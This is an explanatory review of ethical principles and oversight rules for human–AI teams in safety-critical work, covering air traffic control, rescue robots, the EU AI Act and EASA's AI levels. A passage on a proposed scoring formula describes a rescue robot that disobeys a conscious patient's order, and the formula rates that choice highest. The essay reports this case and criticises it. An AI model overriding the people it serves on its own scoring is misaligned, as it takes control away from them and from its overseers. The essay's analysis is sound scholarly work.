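# Ethical principles for human–AI teams in safety-critical work: what the proposals share and where they fall short

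## What a human–AI team is and what it means to be responsible for its actions

A human–AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other's actions to reach a shared goal. Researchers have studied such teams in aviation, medicine, defence, emergency response and road transport. Work in these fields is often safety-critical, meaning that an error can cause death, serious injury or major damage. Researchers, regulators, armed forces and professional bodies have therefore proposed ethical principles for the people who build and use the systems. Though their wording varies, the proposals include accountability, transparency and human control. These are harder to achieve when a system makes autonomous decisions, which it carries out without a person approving them first.

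In a hypothetical example, an air traffic controller works with a system that detects conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. In version A, the system proposes a new heading (a compass direction) for one of the aircraft, and the controller decides whether to send it to the pilot. In version B, the system sends the heading unless the controller objects within a few seconds. In version C, the system sends the heading on its own, and the controller learns of it afterwards. The software that works out the heading could be identical in all three, but only versions B and C involve autonomous decisions. Version B is included because a controller who lets the time run out has not approved the heading.

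### What counts as a team

A human–AI team is more than a person using a tool, but researchers disagree about what else it requires. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 empirical studies, defines a team broadly as people and AI working together towards shared goals. It adds that people should view the AI as "a genuine teammate". Berretta and colleagues (2023) drew a much stricter definition from the literature, which requires unique and complementary capabilities, roles that adapt during the work, mutual sharing of intents, shared mental models and trust.

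Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, doubt that anyone could use the stricter definition to tell a teammate from a tool. They ask what it would mean to share a goal with a computer program, and remark that a generous reader could find team-like qualities in a calculator. They think the difficulty arises because such definitions come from the psychology of all-human teams.

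To see what researchers had studied, they searched three databases for papers with "human–AI team" or a close variant in the title or keywords. They kept 53 papers reporting 54 experiments and coded how the members of each team depended on each other, whether they could swap roles, who led and how information flowed. Five combinations of these features appeared at least three times.

| Type | Members | How the work runs | Who leads | Studies | Example |
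|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person, one AI | In turn: the AI contributes, the person decides | One member | 18 | Labelling images with the help of AI suggestions |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | All at once, in different roles | Shared | 11 | An AI navigator with a human pilot and photographer |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI | Back and forth; usually neither can finish alone | One member | 6 | A person directs a drone that looks for hostages |
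| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI | Back and forth, in the same role | Shared | 4 | Two players on one side in a video game |
| Group equanimity | Three or more | All at once, in the same role | Shared | 3 | A group agreeing on answers to a quiz |

The "AI assistant" and "paired equanimity" types of team have almost nothing in common beyond their size. Hughes and Habli infer from the teams' structure that a finding about shared leadership in a video game will hardly carry over to a person who takes advice and decides alone, but they did not test whether any particular finding transfers. One of them did the coding, and their search missed papers that use the term "human–autonomy teaming". The warning still matters for safety-critical work because so much of the evidence comes from other settings. The most common set-up was one person and one AI trying to win a game.

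Version A of the controller example belongs to the AI assistant type. The controller could do the whole job without the system and makes every final decision, and Hughes and Habli find it hard to say why an AI in that position is more than a tool. If researchers required unique capabilities and an AI that people perceive as a teammate, they would have to exclude this type and both equanimity types, which make up 25 studies, or 46% of the total. Versions B and C fit the assistant type badly because the controller no longer makes the final decision. In the experiments, the AI advised people in 32 studies and managed them in two. Defining a team by mutual dependence alone includes all three versions, but it also groups together arrangements so different that findings about one may be of little use for understanding another.

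Another weakness is that some researchers claim more about teams than their studies can support. For *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers in full to assess what claims each could support. Of 74 papers that appeared to be direct evidence on human–AI teaming, 36 were something else, such as theory or design proposals. Another 27 of the 86 paired just one person with an AI, but 14 of those 27 reported their results in terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination". In one study, endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with AI support. In another, physicians and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive care teams with an AI agent. Only the intensive care study can show how clinicians coordinate with each other.

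Shi and colleagues argue that a log of the system's outputs does not create accountability by itself. Somebody must be able to see the log and to question, correct or sanction what happened, and a study that makes claims about accountability must also state who kept control. Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. Without that detail, a reader of version B of the example would not know whether a shift supervisor could see the countdown or only the controller could.

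These counts describe only the 86 papers and can't be used to estimate rates for the whole field, because Shi and colleagues picked papers where they expected confusion. Applying their categories also took some judgement. Before discussion, one pair of coders agreed on the kind of human arrangement in 9 of 16 papers, and another pair agreed in 7 of 15.

### Supervising a system and teaming with it

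The disagreement over teammates and tools has a practical parallel in two approaches to human control. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) compare them in *Human control of AI systems*, drawing mainly on defence. Under supervisory control, a person plans the task, programs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when something goes wrong and learns from the result. Designers divide the work between person and machine beforehand. Under teaming, the person and the system adapt to each other, and the division of work can change during the task.

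Teaming in this sense requires the person and the system to share an understanding of the task and of each other's limits. They must tell each other about new information, malfunctions and intended actions. Each must at times commit to a course of action so that the other can predict it, and they must develop conventions over repeated missions. A controller who only supervised the conflict detector would watch it and cancel its bad headings. In a team, the detector would also have to warn the controller that a storm had created conditions it could not handle, and the two would then have to redistribute the aircraft between them.

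Tsamados and colleagues favour teaming for systems built on foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on vast amounts of data. These systems process information faster than a supervisor can follow and are poor at reporting their own limits. Their output is also hard to predict, so the supervisor may not know what abnormal behaviour would look like. But teaming depends on some of the same abilities that these systems lack. Tsamados and colleagues concede that a shared picture of the task is the hardest requirement for foundation models to meet, because their inner workings are hard to interpret. They also cite a review by O'Neill and colleagues of 76 experiments on teaming, which found hardly any tests in real-world settings.

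The case for teaming therefore rests more on the failings of supervision than on proof that teaming gives better control. The case is also weaker for a narrow conflict detector without a foundation model, since Tsamados and colleagues accept that supervision can be enough for traditional AI systems. Teaming can also make responsibility harder to assign, because when tasks move between person and system during the work, an investigator can establish who had which task only if somebody recorded each change.

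Writers on human control often describe the person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. Tsamados and colleagues take their definitions from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons, *Losing Humanity*. With a human in the loop, a weapon can select targets and use force only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it acts under the oversight of a person who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input or interaction. For the single act of sending a heading, these positions correspond to versions A, B and C. Machine-learning engineers, however, also say "human in the loop" when people give feedback to improve a model, which is different from approving its decisions.

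An older, finer scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank, who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles and set out ten levels of automation in 1978. Version A is near level 3, where the computer suggests one option that the person need not follow. Version C is close to level 7, where the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. Level 6 resembles version B, except that the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". If the controller cannot judge a heading in a few seconds, version B provides only nominal human oversight and works like version C in practice. Sheridan later described the scale as a rough way of thinking and never meant it as a guideline, but regulators still grade systems in comparable ways. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), for example, uses levels of AI.

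### The senses of "responsible"

A person's place in the loop does not settle who is responsible for the outcome, partly because "responsible" has several meanings. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) build on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish four of them. They start from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", where the actor can be an AI system, an individual or an institution, and the occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence.

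*Causal responsibility* means being a cause of the occurrence. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Many actors can pass this test at once, and passing it does not imply fault.

*Role responsibility* covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues set four criteria for a fair assignment. The role should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the abilities and support available, and not conflict with the actor's other tasks or duties. As an example of an unrealistic assignment, they describe a driver who is expected to take over instantly from a self-driving car.

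*Moral responsibility*, in the sense of being a fitting target of blame, has stricter conditions. The actor must have helped cause the consequences, been able to foresee them, and been able in practice to choose otherwise. To deserve blame, the actor must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people may expect of each other.

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm, and its conditions vary with the branch of law. In common-law countries, a defendant is liable for negligence only if they owed a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. Most serious crimes require a state of mind as well as an act. By contrast, strict product liability does not depend on negligence, and an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrong.

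*Accountability* is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Porter and colleagues use the word to mean deserving blame, but a person can have this duty without deserving blame. For example, a surgeon may have to explain a death to a review board despite having done nothing wrong.

In this framework, an AI system can cause outcomes and have tasks, but it cannot hold duties, deserve blame or be liable. No legal system treats it as a person, and Porter and colleagues argue that it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose to act differently. They start from this position, which they describe as dominant, and do not defend it at length.

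### Who is responsible in each version

Suppose the conflict detector picks a bad heading. The aircraft turns into the path of a third one, the two collide and people die. Assume also, for this example only, that the controller, the employer and the system's manufacturer each owe a duty of care to the people on board.

In version A, the controller helped cause the collision by sending the heading. The system that proposed the heading also contributed, as did the employer and manufacturer whose decisions put the system into service. The controller's role was to judge the proposal, and they could have refused it. Whether they are to blame depends on what they knew and how careful they were. If the third aircraft was plainly visible on the display and a careful colleague would have checked, the controller deserves blame and may be liable for negligence, in which case the employer would be vicariously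 liable. If the display left the third aircraft out, both blame and legal liability shift towards the manufacturer or the employer.

Version B replaces the controller's action with an omission. The controller's silence still passes the causal test, because an objection would have stopped the message. But a controller who is giving instructions to another pilot when the countdown starts may have no practical chance to object, and a role that requires an objection then fails the criteria of achievability and freedom from conflict.

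Porter and colleagues discuss a similar invented case, in which a remote operator loses the link to a crewless ship just before a collision. They do not hold the operator morally responsible for the steering signal that never arrived, but they accept that the operator may deserve blame for failing to raise an alarm. By the same reasoning, the controller in version B is morally responsible only for what was possible in the few seconds available, and the employer is responsible for having set that amount of time. But if the law imposed an absolute duty, which applies however hard a person tries to meet it, the controller might be legally liable without deserving blame.

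In version C the controller takes no part in sending the heading and bears no moral responsibility for it. But if the job still includes watching the traffic, and there was time to turn the aircraft back, the controller may be at fault for not doing so. The manufacturer and the employer made the more important choice earlier, when they allowed the system to send headings alone. They had control over that choice but may not have had the necessary foresight, because machine-learning systems act without explicit instructions for each situation. Porter and colleagues maintain that responsibility must trace back to people or institutions, but their own conditions leave room for a collision that nobody could have foreseen. Such a collision would create a responsibility gap, where blame seems due for a harm although no person meets the conditions for deserving it. The families of the dead might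 still have a claim under strict product liability.

Accountability moves away from the controller too. After a collision in version A, an investigator can ask the controller why the heading seemed right. In version C the controller has no reasons to give, so the employer and the manufacturer have to explain the heading, and they can do so only if they kept records of what the system received and sent.

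## Principles that researchers have proposed for human–AI teams

Researchers disagree about where ethical principles for human–AI teams should apply. Some address the people who design the team. Others want the system itself to weigh right and wrong, or put the burden on the people who train with it and decide when to use it. Most of the proposals are based on argument and earlier literature rather than trials with working teams, so their value depends largely on how well the reasoning works in specific cases.

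### Principles for the people who design the team

The oldest of these proposals is Carol Smith's *Designing Trustworthy AI* (2019). Smith, a researcher in human–machine interaction at the Software Engineering Institute, drew her framework from existing ethical codes and from good practice in software development and human–computer interaction. She holds that human–machine teams are strongest when people can trust the system to behave as expected, safely, securely and understandably. Developers therefore have to learn what users need and what worries them, for example by running usability tests to find out whether people understand how the system works. A summary of her work by SEI Podcasts (2020) also stresses diverse development teams, ethical standards and responsibilities that continue once the system is in operation. In the air traffic example, a usability test could show whether controllers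 understand why the conflict detector proposes a heading, but not whether the detector should ever send one without approval.

Ang, Sankaran and Liu, in *Advancing sociotechnical systems theory* (2025), give designers a much longer list of 34 principles for human–robot teams. They start from sociotechnical theory, which grew out of 1950s studies of how new technology affected work. Those studies found that a technical change could reduce both productivity and job satisfaction, and the theory holds that organisations should design the machines and the social side of work together. Ang and colleagues adapted 26 principles from this tradition. One is that designers should specify only what is essential and leave people free to choose their methods. Another is that the team should deal with deviations as close as possible to where they start.

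They added eight principles because the older ones assumed that people would adapt to a machine that stayed much the same, but a robot that learns also changes during the work. The new principles cover adaptive autonomy, readiness for future technology, mental workload, shared understanding, ethics, transparency and explainability, trustworthiness, and unpredictable behaviour. Under the ethics principle, designers should provide for informed consent, a fair distribution of risks and benefits, and safety measures that anticipate unintended effects. Under the principle on unpredictable behaviour, operators should be able to monitor and override the robot.

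Some of these principles can conflict. Adaptive autonomy means the robot's share of the decisions changes with the complexity and importance of the task. A conflict detector built this way might require the controller's approval in quiet periods but send headings without it in heavy traffic, when the controller has the least attention to spare for overriding the system. Ang and colleagues sort the principles into seven themes without ranking them, so designers have to settle such conflicts themselves. Accountability is not one of the 34 principles, although they mention it as a benefit of ethical and trustworthy design.

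The three of them observed the design of human–robot teams for three years, then assessed the principles individually and in face-to-face debate. This gives the list some grounding in practice, but the people who proposed the new principles also judged how well they fitted. Ang and colleagues call for extensive practical testing. STS Roundtable's *STS Principles for the temporary sociotechnical system* (2026), a handout for a June 2026 panel discussion, adapts twelve of the principles to human–AI teams, including all eight new ones, but reports no results from using them.

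Designers cannot fully determine how a team behaves, because teammates also pick up norms from each other. Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues model this process in *Modeling and Guiding the Creation of Ethical Human-AI Teams* (2021). They assume that people and AI systems each bring an "ethical ideology", meaning values that influence their work. Teammates reveal these values through what they communicate and how they do the task, and over time they form a common set. The team's values then influence each member, so an AI system should be able to adapt to the team it joins.

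Flathmann and colleagues also want requirements from outside the team. They propose courses in the ethical use of AI, a common baseline for AI ethics, and evaluations of the team's interactions and results against its own standards and outside regulations. These checks are essential because a system that adapts to its team can learn bad habits. If a rescue crew often skips a safety check when it is in a hurry, the robot may learn to skip it too. An organisation that used the model would have to decide which of the system's values the team may never change. The research on ethical ideology that Flathmann and colleagues cite concerns adolescents online and Generation Y at work, so it cannot show that values would merge in the same way between a person and a machine.

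### Scoring ethical choices in a collapsed building

Pflanzer, Traylor and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics in human–AI teaming*, propose a numerical score to put a system's values in a form that a computer can use. They begin with nine principles that recur in writing on AI ethics: fairness, privacy, safety and security, human control, transparency and explainability, accountability, human values, professional responsibility, and sustainable development. But they find few practical models for evaluating a system's ethics, so they turn to a psychological account of how people make moral judgements.

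This account, the Agent–Deed–Consequence model, divides a moral judgement into three parts. People consider the character of whoever acts, the action itself and its results. The three parts correspond to three traditions in ethics: virtue ethics, which judges character; deontology, which judges actions by duties and rights; and consequentialism, which judges outcomes. Pflanzer and colleagues want the system to rate a proposed action from 1 to 5 on each part. A programmer or user decides how much each rating counts, and the system adds up the results:

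Moral value = (W_A × A) + (W_D × D) + (W_C × C)

A, D and C are the ratings for agent, deed and consequence, and each W is a weight. The formula can only compare actions that come from another source.

To demonstrate it, Pflanzer and colleagues describe a robot searching a partly collapsed building that could come down at any moment. The robot finds a conscious person with a trapped leg and an unconscious person with a bleeding head wound. Two more people are deeper inside, but the robot cannot know this.

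In scenario 1, the robot amputates without the conscious person's consent and takes both people out. They recover, but the two people deeper inside do not get out. In scenario 2, the robot obtains consent for the amputation and then suggests looking for other survivors. The patient orders it to take the two of them out first, and it obeys, with the same result as in scenario 1. In scenario 3, the robot again obtains consent to amputate and receives the same order, but it disobeys and keeps searching. All four people survive.

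Pflanzer and colleagues compare consequence weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The scores below assume that the weights add up to 1 and that, in the first two weightings, agent and deed share the remainder equally. The last column is an added variation in which character counts most.

| Scenario | Agent | Deed | Consequence | Weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | Weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
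| 1. Amputates without consent, then leaves | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 2. Obtains consent and obeys the order | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 3. Obtains consent but disobeys the order | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

Scenario 3 scores highest under the first two weightings, and Pflanzer and colleagues conclude that the robot would judge further searching to be the most ethical choice. Scenario 2 is one point ahead of scenario 3 on agent and two points behind on consequence, so it scores higher only when the agent weight is more than twice the consequence weight. The weighting in the last column meets this condition, so the robot would obey the patient.

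Every scenario gets a 4 for the deed, so the deed weight cannot change their order, and putting all the weight on the deed would make all three tie. This is a serious weakness, because a deontologist would condemn amputating a conscious person's leg without asking. The formula could reflect that objection through the deed rating, but giving every scenario the same rating prevents it from affecting the order.

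The explanations for the ratings show how this happened. In scenario 1, Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge that the robot did not obtain consent, but they credit it with choosing the most efficient way to try to save both people. In scenario 2, they approve of the consent but note that the robot did not save more people. The consequence rating already covers that outcome, so the failure to rescue the other two seems to count twice. The disobedience in scenario 3 lowers the agent rating, although disobeying is surely also an action.

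Suppose a different rater gave the deed a 1 in scenario 1, because consent was missing, and a 5 in scenario 2. In scenario 3, this rater might give it a 2, because the robot disobeyed the patient and put two people at greater risk. With a consequence weight of 0.4, scenario 2 would beat scenario 3 by 4.2 to 3.8. With a weight of 0.6, scenario 3 would win by the same margin. Choosing between these weights made no difference to the order with the first rater's scores, but here it would decide whether the robot obeys.

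Pflanzer and colleagues also recognise that nobody can know the consequences for certain at the time of the decision, so either the system must predict them or people must rate them afterwards. Scenario 3 is rated 5 for its consequences only because the building stayed up. If we use their original ratings but assume that further searching either saves everyone (rated 5) or kills everyone (rated 1), searching scores higher than obeying only when the chance of success is above about 69% with a consequence weight of 0.4, or about 58% with a weight of 0.6. A robot that doesn't know whether anyone else is in the building has little basis for estimating that chance.

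Adding up the ratings also departs from the psychological model, which predicts a negative judgement if any of the three parts is negative. In the sum, a good consequence can make up for a terrible deed. With a consequence weight of 0.6, an action rated 4 for agent, 1 for deed and 5 for consequence scores 4.0, higher than the 3.6 for obeying the patient in scenario 2. A survey based on the same model found that agent, deed and consequence each influenced professional philosophers' judgements of everyday driving. It also found interactions between some of the three, which a sum with fixed weights leaves out.

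The score does have a practical advantage for accountability because it expresses priorities as numbers, and Pflanzer and colleagues want a human to answer for the chosen weights. They also think adjustable weights avoid a long argument over which ethical theory is best. But as the re-rated example shows, the ratings can matter as much as the weights, and the system assigns the ratings. An investigator would need to know why the robot gave an amputation without consent a 4, as well as who set the weight for consequences at 0.6.

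### Whether an AI system can be an ethical teammate

Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible (use of) AI*, think that describing a system as ethical is dangerous. They work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and Joseph Lyons is also a co-author of Pflanzer's. Their main objection is that terms such as "ethical AI" and "responsible AI" can suggest that the machine has the duty to behave ethically. Behaving ethically often requires knowing who is involved, what they value and how their norms change with the situation. They argue that AI is poorly suited to understanding such context, and that people who expect ethical conduct from it will expect too much.

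Lyons and colleagues also argue that people have trouble reading a machine's intentions. They imagine a rescue robot that tells a victim it is interested in helping. The victim would take this as a commitment, but the robot then drives past because it is following a pre-programmed route and has no authority to leave it. They add that people tend to prefer humans as moral decision-makers, even when machines perform better.

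People's dislike of moral decisions by machines may limit how widely they accept a system, but it does not show that the system decides badly. The argument about context is stronger because it concerns the quality of the decisions. However, it applies to the technology of 2023, mostly machine-learning systems for narrow purposes, and would weaken if later systems handled context better.

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the term "responsible AI" to mean that using AI demands more responsibility from people and organisations, not that any duty passes to the machine. People and organisations must answer for what the system does and for choosing to use it. Principles should therefore address them, because only they can take responsibility. This argument applies however capable the system is. A robot might choose well in every rescue and still be unable to answer for the decision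 to send it into the building.

Those who want the system to reason ethically reply that people will not always be available to do so. Pflanzer and colleagues note that some life-or-death situations leave no time for meaningful human input, and the US defence research agency DARPA already has a programme, In the Moment, on systems that could make triage decisions in combat without human oversight. A robot that must choose between two victims needs a rule for choosing, and even a rule that only minimises travel time determines who gets help first. Pflanzer and colleagues try to address the concern about responsibility by making a person accountable for the weights. They present this as an interim measure until AI no longer needs supervision, "if that day ever comes".

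Cañas (2022), in *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents*, goes further and gives the system a share of the responsibility. He argues that two people who collaborate share responsibility for the result because each supervises the other. He wants a person and an AI system to share responsibility in the same way, each according to how well it supervised the other. In his example, a driver and an AI system control a car together, and the car hits a pedestrian because the driver misread what the system was doing. He concludes that if neither did anything wrong separately, the fault lies in the design of their interaction.

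Investigators could use that insight without treating the car as responsible, by examining how the system communicated with the driver as well as which of the two made the mistake. The claim of shared responsibility is harder to accept. Cañas treats an agent as accountable if it can explain its actions, but a car that explained itself still could not face consequences. It cannot pay compensation, and losing its licence would not matter to it. If a court or an employer assigned it 40% of the responsibility, nobody would bear that share unless a person or organisation took it over.

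The two sides are closer in practice than their language suggests. Lyons and colleagues support research on machine ethics and accept that a robot could recognise and explain a broken norm within a narrow task. They would also use run-time assurance, software that checks a system while it operates and changes its output when necessary. Pflanzer and colleagues leave the choice of weights to people. The two sides still disagree about how much authority the system should have. In the collapsed building, a robot that acted on the highest score would overrule a conscious patient's order. Lyons and colleagues argue that people are better placed to judge how values apply in a particular context, and the fragility of the scores supports their caution. For a rescue service, using the formula to advise a person would be far less risky than letting the robot act on the result.

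### Preparing people to use and handle the system

If people do most of the ethical work, they need to be prepared for it. Lyons and colleagues recommend five areas for research and development, mainly for military use. They want developers, leaders and users to learn the basics of ethics and AI, including cases where AI has caused ethical problems. Developers should document each model and its training data. Designers should study what people value in a task and build understandable interfaces. In narrow applications, run-time assurance should keep outputs within limits. People should also train with the system.

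The documentation would include model cards, which are short descriptions of a model's purpose, training, expected performance and weaknesses. Lyons and colleagues suggest testing whether users understand a card well enough to limit their use of the model to suit. A controller who read that the conflict detector had never been trained on severe storms would know not to rely on it during one. The card would be less useful for judging a particular heading when the detector makes a mistake in ordinary weather, within its stated limits.

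Joint training is meant to fill part of that gap. People would watch the system deal with increasingly difficult and uncertain situations, including morally contentious ones, until they could predict how it would behave. Lyons and colleagues think that varied and challenging scenarios would give people more accurate expectations. They base this on research into how human teams develop a shared understanding of the task, so researchers still need to show that teams with AI would benefit too.

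In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes a "humans-as-handlers" approach, which centres on joint training. It covers fields such as medicine and defence, but focuses mostly on defence. Wood argues that people should think of themselves as handlers of autonomous and opaque systems, as a soldier is of a combat assault dog. Handlers can train a dog to be highly reliable, but they cannot see into its mind, and it may still act against their wishes. They rely on a feel, gained through long familiarity, for when it is likely to misbehave.

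Wood prefers the dog analogy to two others from the military literature. Comparing AI systems to child soldiers evokes the moral and legal wrong of using children in war, and suggests more unpredictability than an army should accept in a weapon. The centaur analogy, which draws on a creature that is half human and half horse, suggests that person and machine are fused, and so hides the system's capacity to operate independently. The dog analogy reflects that independence and makes clear that the human is in charge.

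The analogy leads to duties at each stage of a system's life. Designers can help by giving handlers information they can understand. Handlers should take part in training the system and try to trick or break it, so that they learn where it fails. In the field, they must decide whether its use would be lawful and halt a strike if the danger to civilians is too great. Afterwards, they should help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining. Under these duties, the armed forces could no longer buy a finished system and hand it to whoever is on duty.

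Wood points out where the analogy fails. A fault in networked software can spread across many weapons at once, while a frightened dog's mistake is its own. AI systems can also fail because of poisoned training data or electronic attack, so a handler must watch for different warning signs. Emotional attachment is another risk, since soldiers may endanger themselves for equipment that is supposed to be replaceable. Wood mentions a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

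Wood argues that AI systems are not agents, at least not yet, but that handlers should view them as collaborators because this encourages more care than treating them like hammers. Lyons and colleagues' worry about attributing human qualities to machines applies here too, since viewing a system as a collaborator could remind a soldier of its independence but also make the soldier trust it too much. Wood leaves the balance between attachment and detachment to institutions and training.

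The proposal relies heavily on the idea that familiarity helps people predict failures. Wood concedes that trust gained through familiarity may not translate directly into predictability, and that handlers will also need some technical knowledge. Pet owners, for instance, often sense when something is wrong but are not always good at predicting what their animals will do. AI systems may be even harder to learn. If a software update changes a system's behaviour overnight, the handler's experience of the old version could mislead them.

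Wood expects the approach to help close responsibility gaps, because the handler is responsible for whatever the system does. Naming a responsible person in advance gives an investigator somebody to question, but that person doesn't necessarily deserve the blame, since Porter and colleagues' conditions include foresight and a real choice. A handler would meet those conditions if they had helped to train the system, knew that it confused ambulances with military trucks and released it near a hospital. A handler who had received the system a week earlier, with no access to its training and no authority to refuse the mission, would not meet them, and responsibility would fall mainly on the commanders who sent the handler out unprepared, and on the manufacturer if it had concealed the fault.

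## Principles issued by regulators, armed forces and professional bodies

Institutional principles differ in force as well as in content, and some of the most detailed do not yet bind anyone. A regulator can refuse to approve a conflict detector that lacks a controller override, which a researcher can only recommend. Armed forces can turn a principle into an order. A pilots' association can do neither, although its opposition can make a system hard to introduce.

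### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (Article 14). This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that will use it.

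The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. The provider must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

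Article 14 does not rule out autonomous decisions. Version B of the air traffic example could comply if the countdown gave the controller enough time to assess the heading. Version C might comply if the controller could still override a bad heading before the aircraft came too close. The duty on automation bias looks easier to satisfy, since a provider might meet it with a warning in the manual, but a controller who has read the warning may still accept a bad heading.

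Providers do not have to comply yet. The European Parliament approved a postponement on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (McGinley, 2026, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*). According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as biometrics and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in products that other EU laws already cover. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but legislators wanted more time to prepare technical standards.

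The postponement could have effects long after 2028, because the Act will cover high-risk systems already in service on those dates only if their designs change significantly afterwards. A hospital could install a diagnostic system in early 2028 and run it for years without Article 14 applying, as long as the manufacturer did not significantly change the design. Medical device law would still apply to the system.

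The Act also applies differently across industries. According to Mondaq, its high-risk rules apply directly to medical devices, but for civil aviation, motor vehicles and rail it relies mainly on sector laws to incorporate requirements for AI. It excludes systems used only for military purposes. A surgeon, a pilot and a soldier could therefore use similar software under very different oversight duties.

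Four months after the postponement took effect, two groups that advise the European Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, warned against weakening the rules. In a non-binding joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (16 November 2026), they recommend leaving lower-risk uses of AI free to develop faster, with stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate systems independently of the companies that make them, and to learn from failures and near misses.

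Reversibility is a useful addition to the usual concern with autonomy. A controller may have a minute to correct a bad heading, but nobody can undo an amputation or a missile strike. Two equally autonomous systems could therefore need very different safeguards.

The advisers also call for protecting human agency. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary on the statement, asks in its title whose agency they mean. In safety-critical work, the answer affects what a safeguard has to do. Letting a surgeon override a system protects the surgeon's agency, but the patient's agency depends on whether the patient can consent to or refuse the treatment.

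### EASA's levels of AI

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is responsible for proposing how aviation rules should take account of the AI Act. In its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), which predates the Act, EASA embraced seven requirements for trustworthy AI. An expert group had proposed them to the European Commission in 2019, in guidelines that created no legal duties. The requirements are human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

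The roadmap sorts AI into levels by the relationship between the system and its human user. EASA (2026) summarised the levels in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. In June 2026 the agency also published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, which is draft technical guidance. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, describes how the draft subdivides the levels. The last column of the table applies the levels to air traffic control.

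| Level | What the system does | Sub-levels in the 2026 draft | Air traffic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision | Not described in the blog post | Software that filters radar data in the background |
| 1 | Assists a person, who makes the decisions | 1A: improves what the person perceives; 1B: helps the person choose | Version A (1B) |
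| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight | 2A: helps the person reach their own goal; 2B: pursues a shared goal with the person | Version B, if the countdown is long enough |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | 3A: a person can step in when alerted; 3B: no person is involved | Version C, most likely |

EASA uses "human–AI teaming" more narrowly than most researchers do. In the 2024 version of the concept paper the term covered Level 2, but the 2026 draft limits it to Level 2B. The "AI assistant" arrangements that made up the largest group in Hughes and Habli's review would be Level 1, so EASA would not call them teams.

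The levels describe how much authority the system has, but the time available to the human can be just as important. Version B is classified as Level 2, but if the countdown is too short, it works like version C. EASA warns more generally that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

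Version C is hard to place because the controller learns of the heading only after the crew has received it. Earlier definitions would have put it above Level 2. According to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, Level 2 once meant that a person could intervene in every decision. At Level 3A, a person supervised the system and could override it when safety or security required, and at Level 3B nobody could override it.

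Guillaume Soudain, who led EASA's work on AI, told Aviation Week that none of these cases would "fully escape human oversight", because people would fully oversee the design phase. This stretches the meaning of oversight, because design reviewers may prevent many errors but will not be there to stop the system from sending a bad heading.

### What replaces the overseer at Level 3

Proposed Issue 03 is EASA's first detailed attempt to address Level 3. EASA (2026) announced a ten-week consultation on it, ending on 12 August 2026, and said Level 3 would open the way to operations in which the human user is remote or not present at all. According to mefby, the draft proposes two substitutes for an on-site overseer: remote oversight, in which a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which a separate automated system emulates a watchful human.

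Remote oversight depends on the system detecting when it needs human help. If the conflict detector sends a bad heading but rates it as reliable, it will not trigger an alert, and the remote controller may not look at the screen until it is too late. An independent monitor could catch some of these errors if it used different data or methods.

According to mefby, both arrangements are meant to satisfy Article 14. It is doubtful that delegated oversight does, because Article 14 requires that human beings can oversee the system effectively. A second machine may make the first one safer without meeting that requirement. EASA has some freedom, because legislators must take the AI Act's requirements into account in aviation rules but need not apply them word for word.

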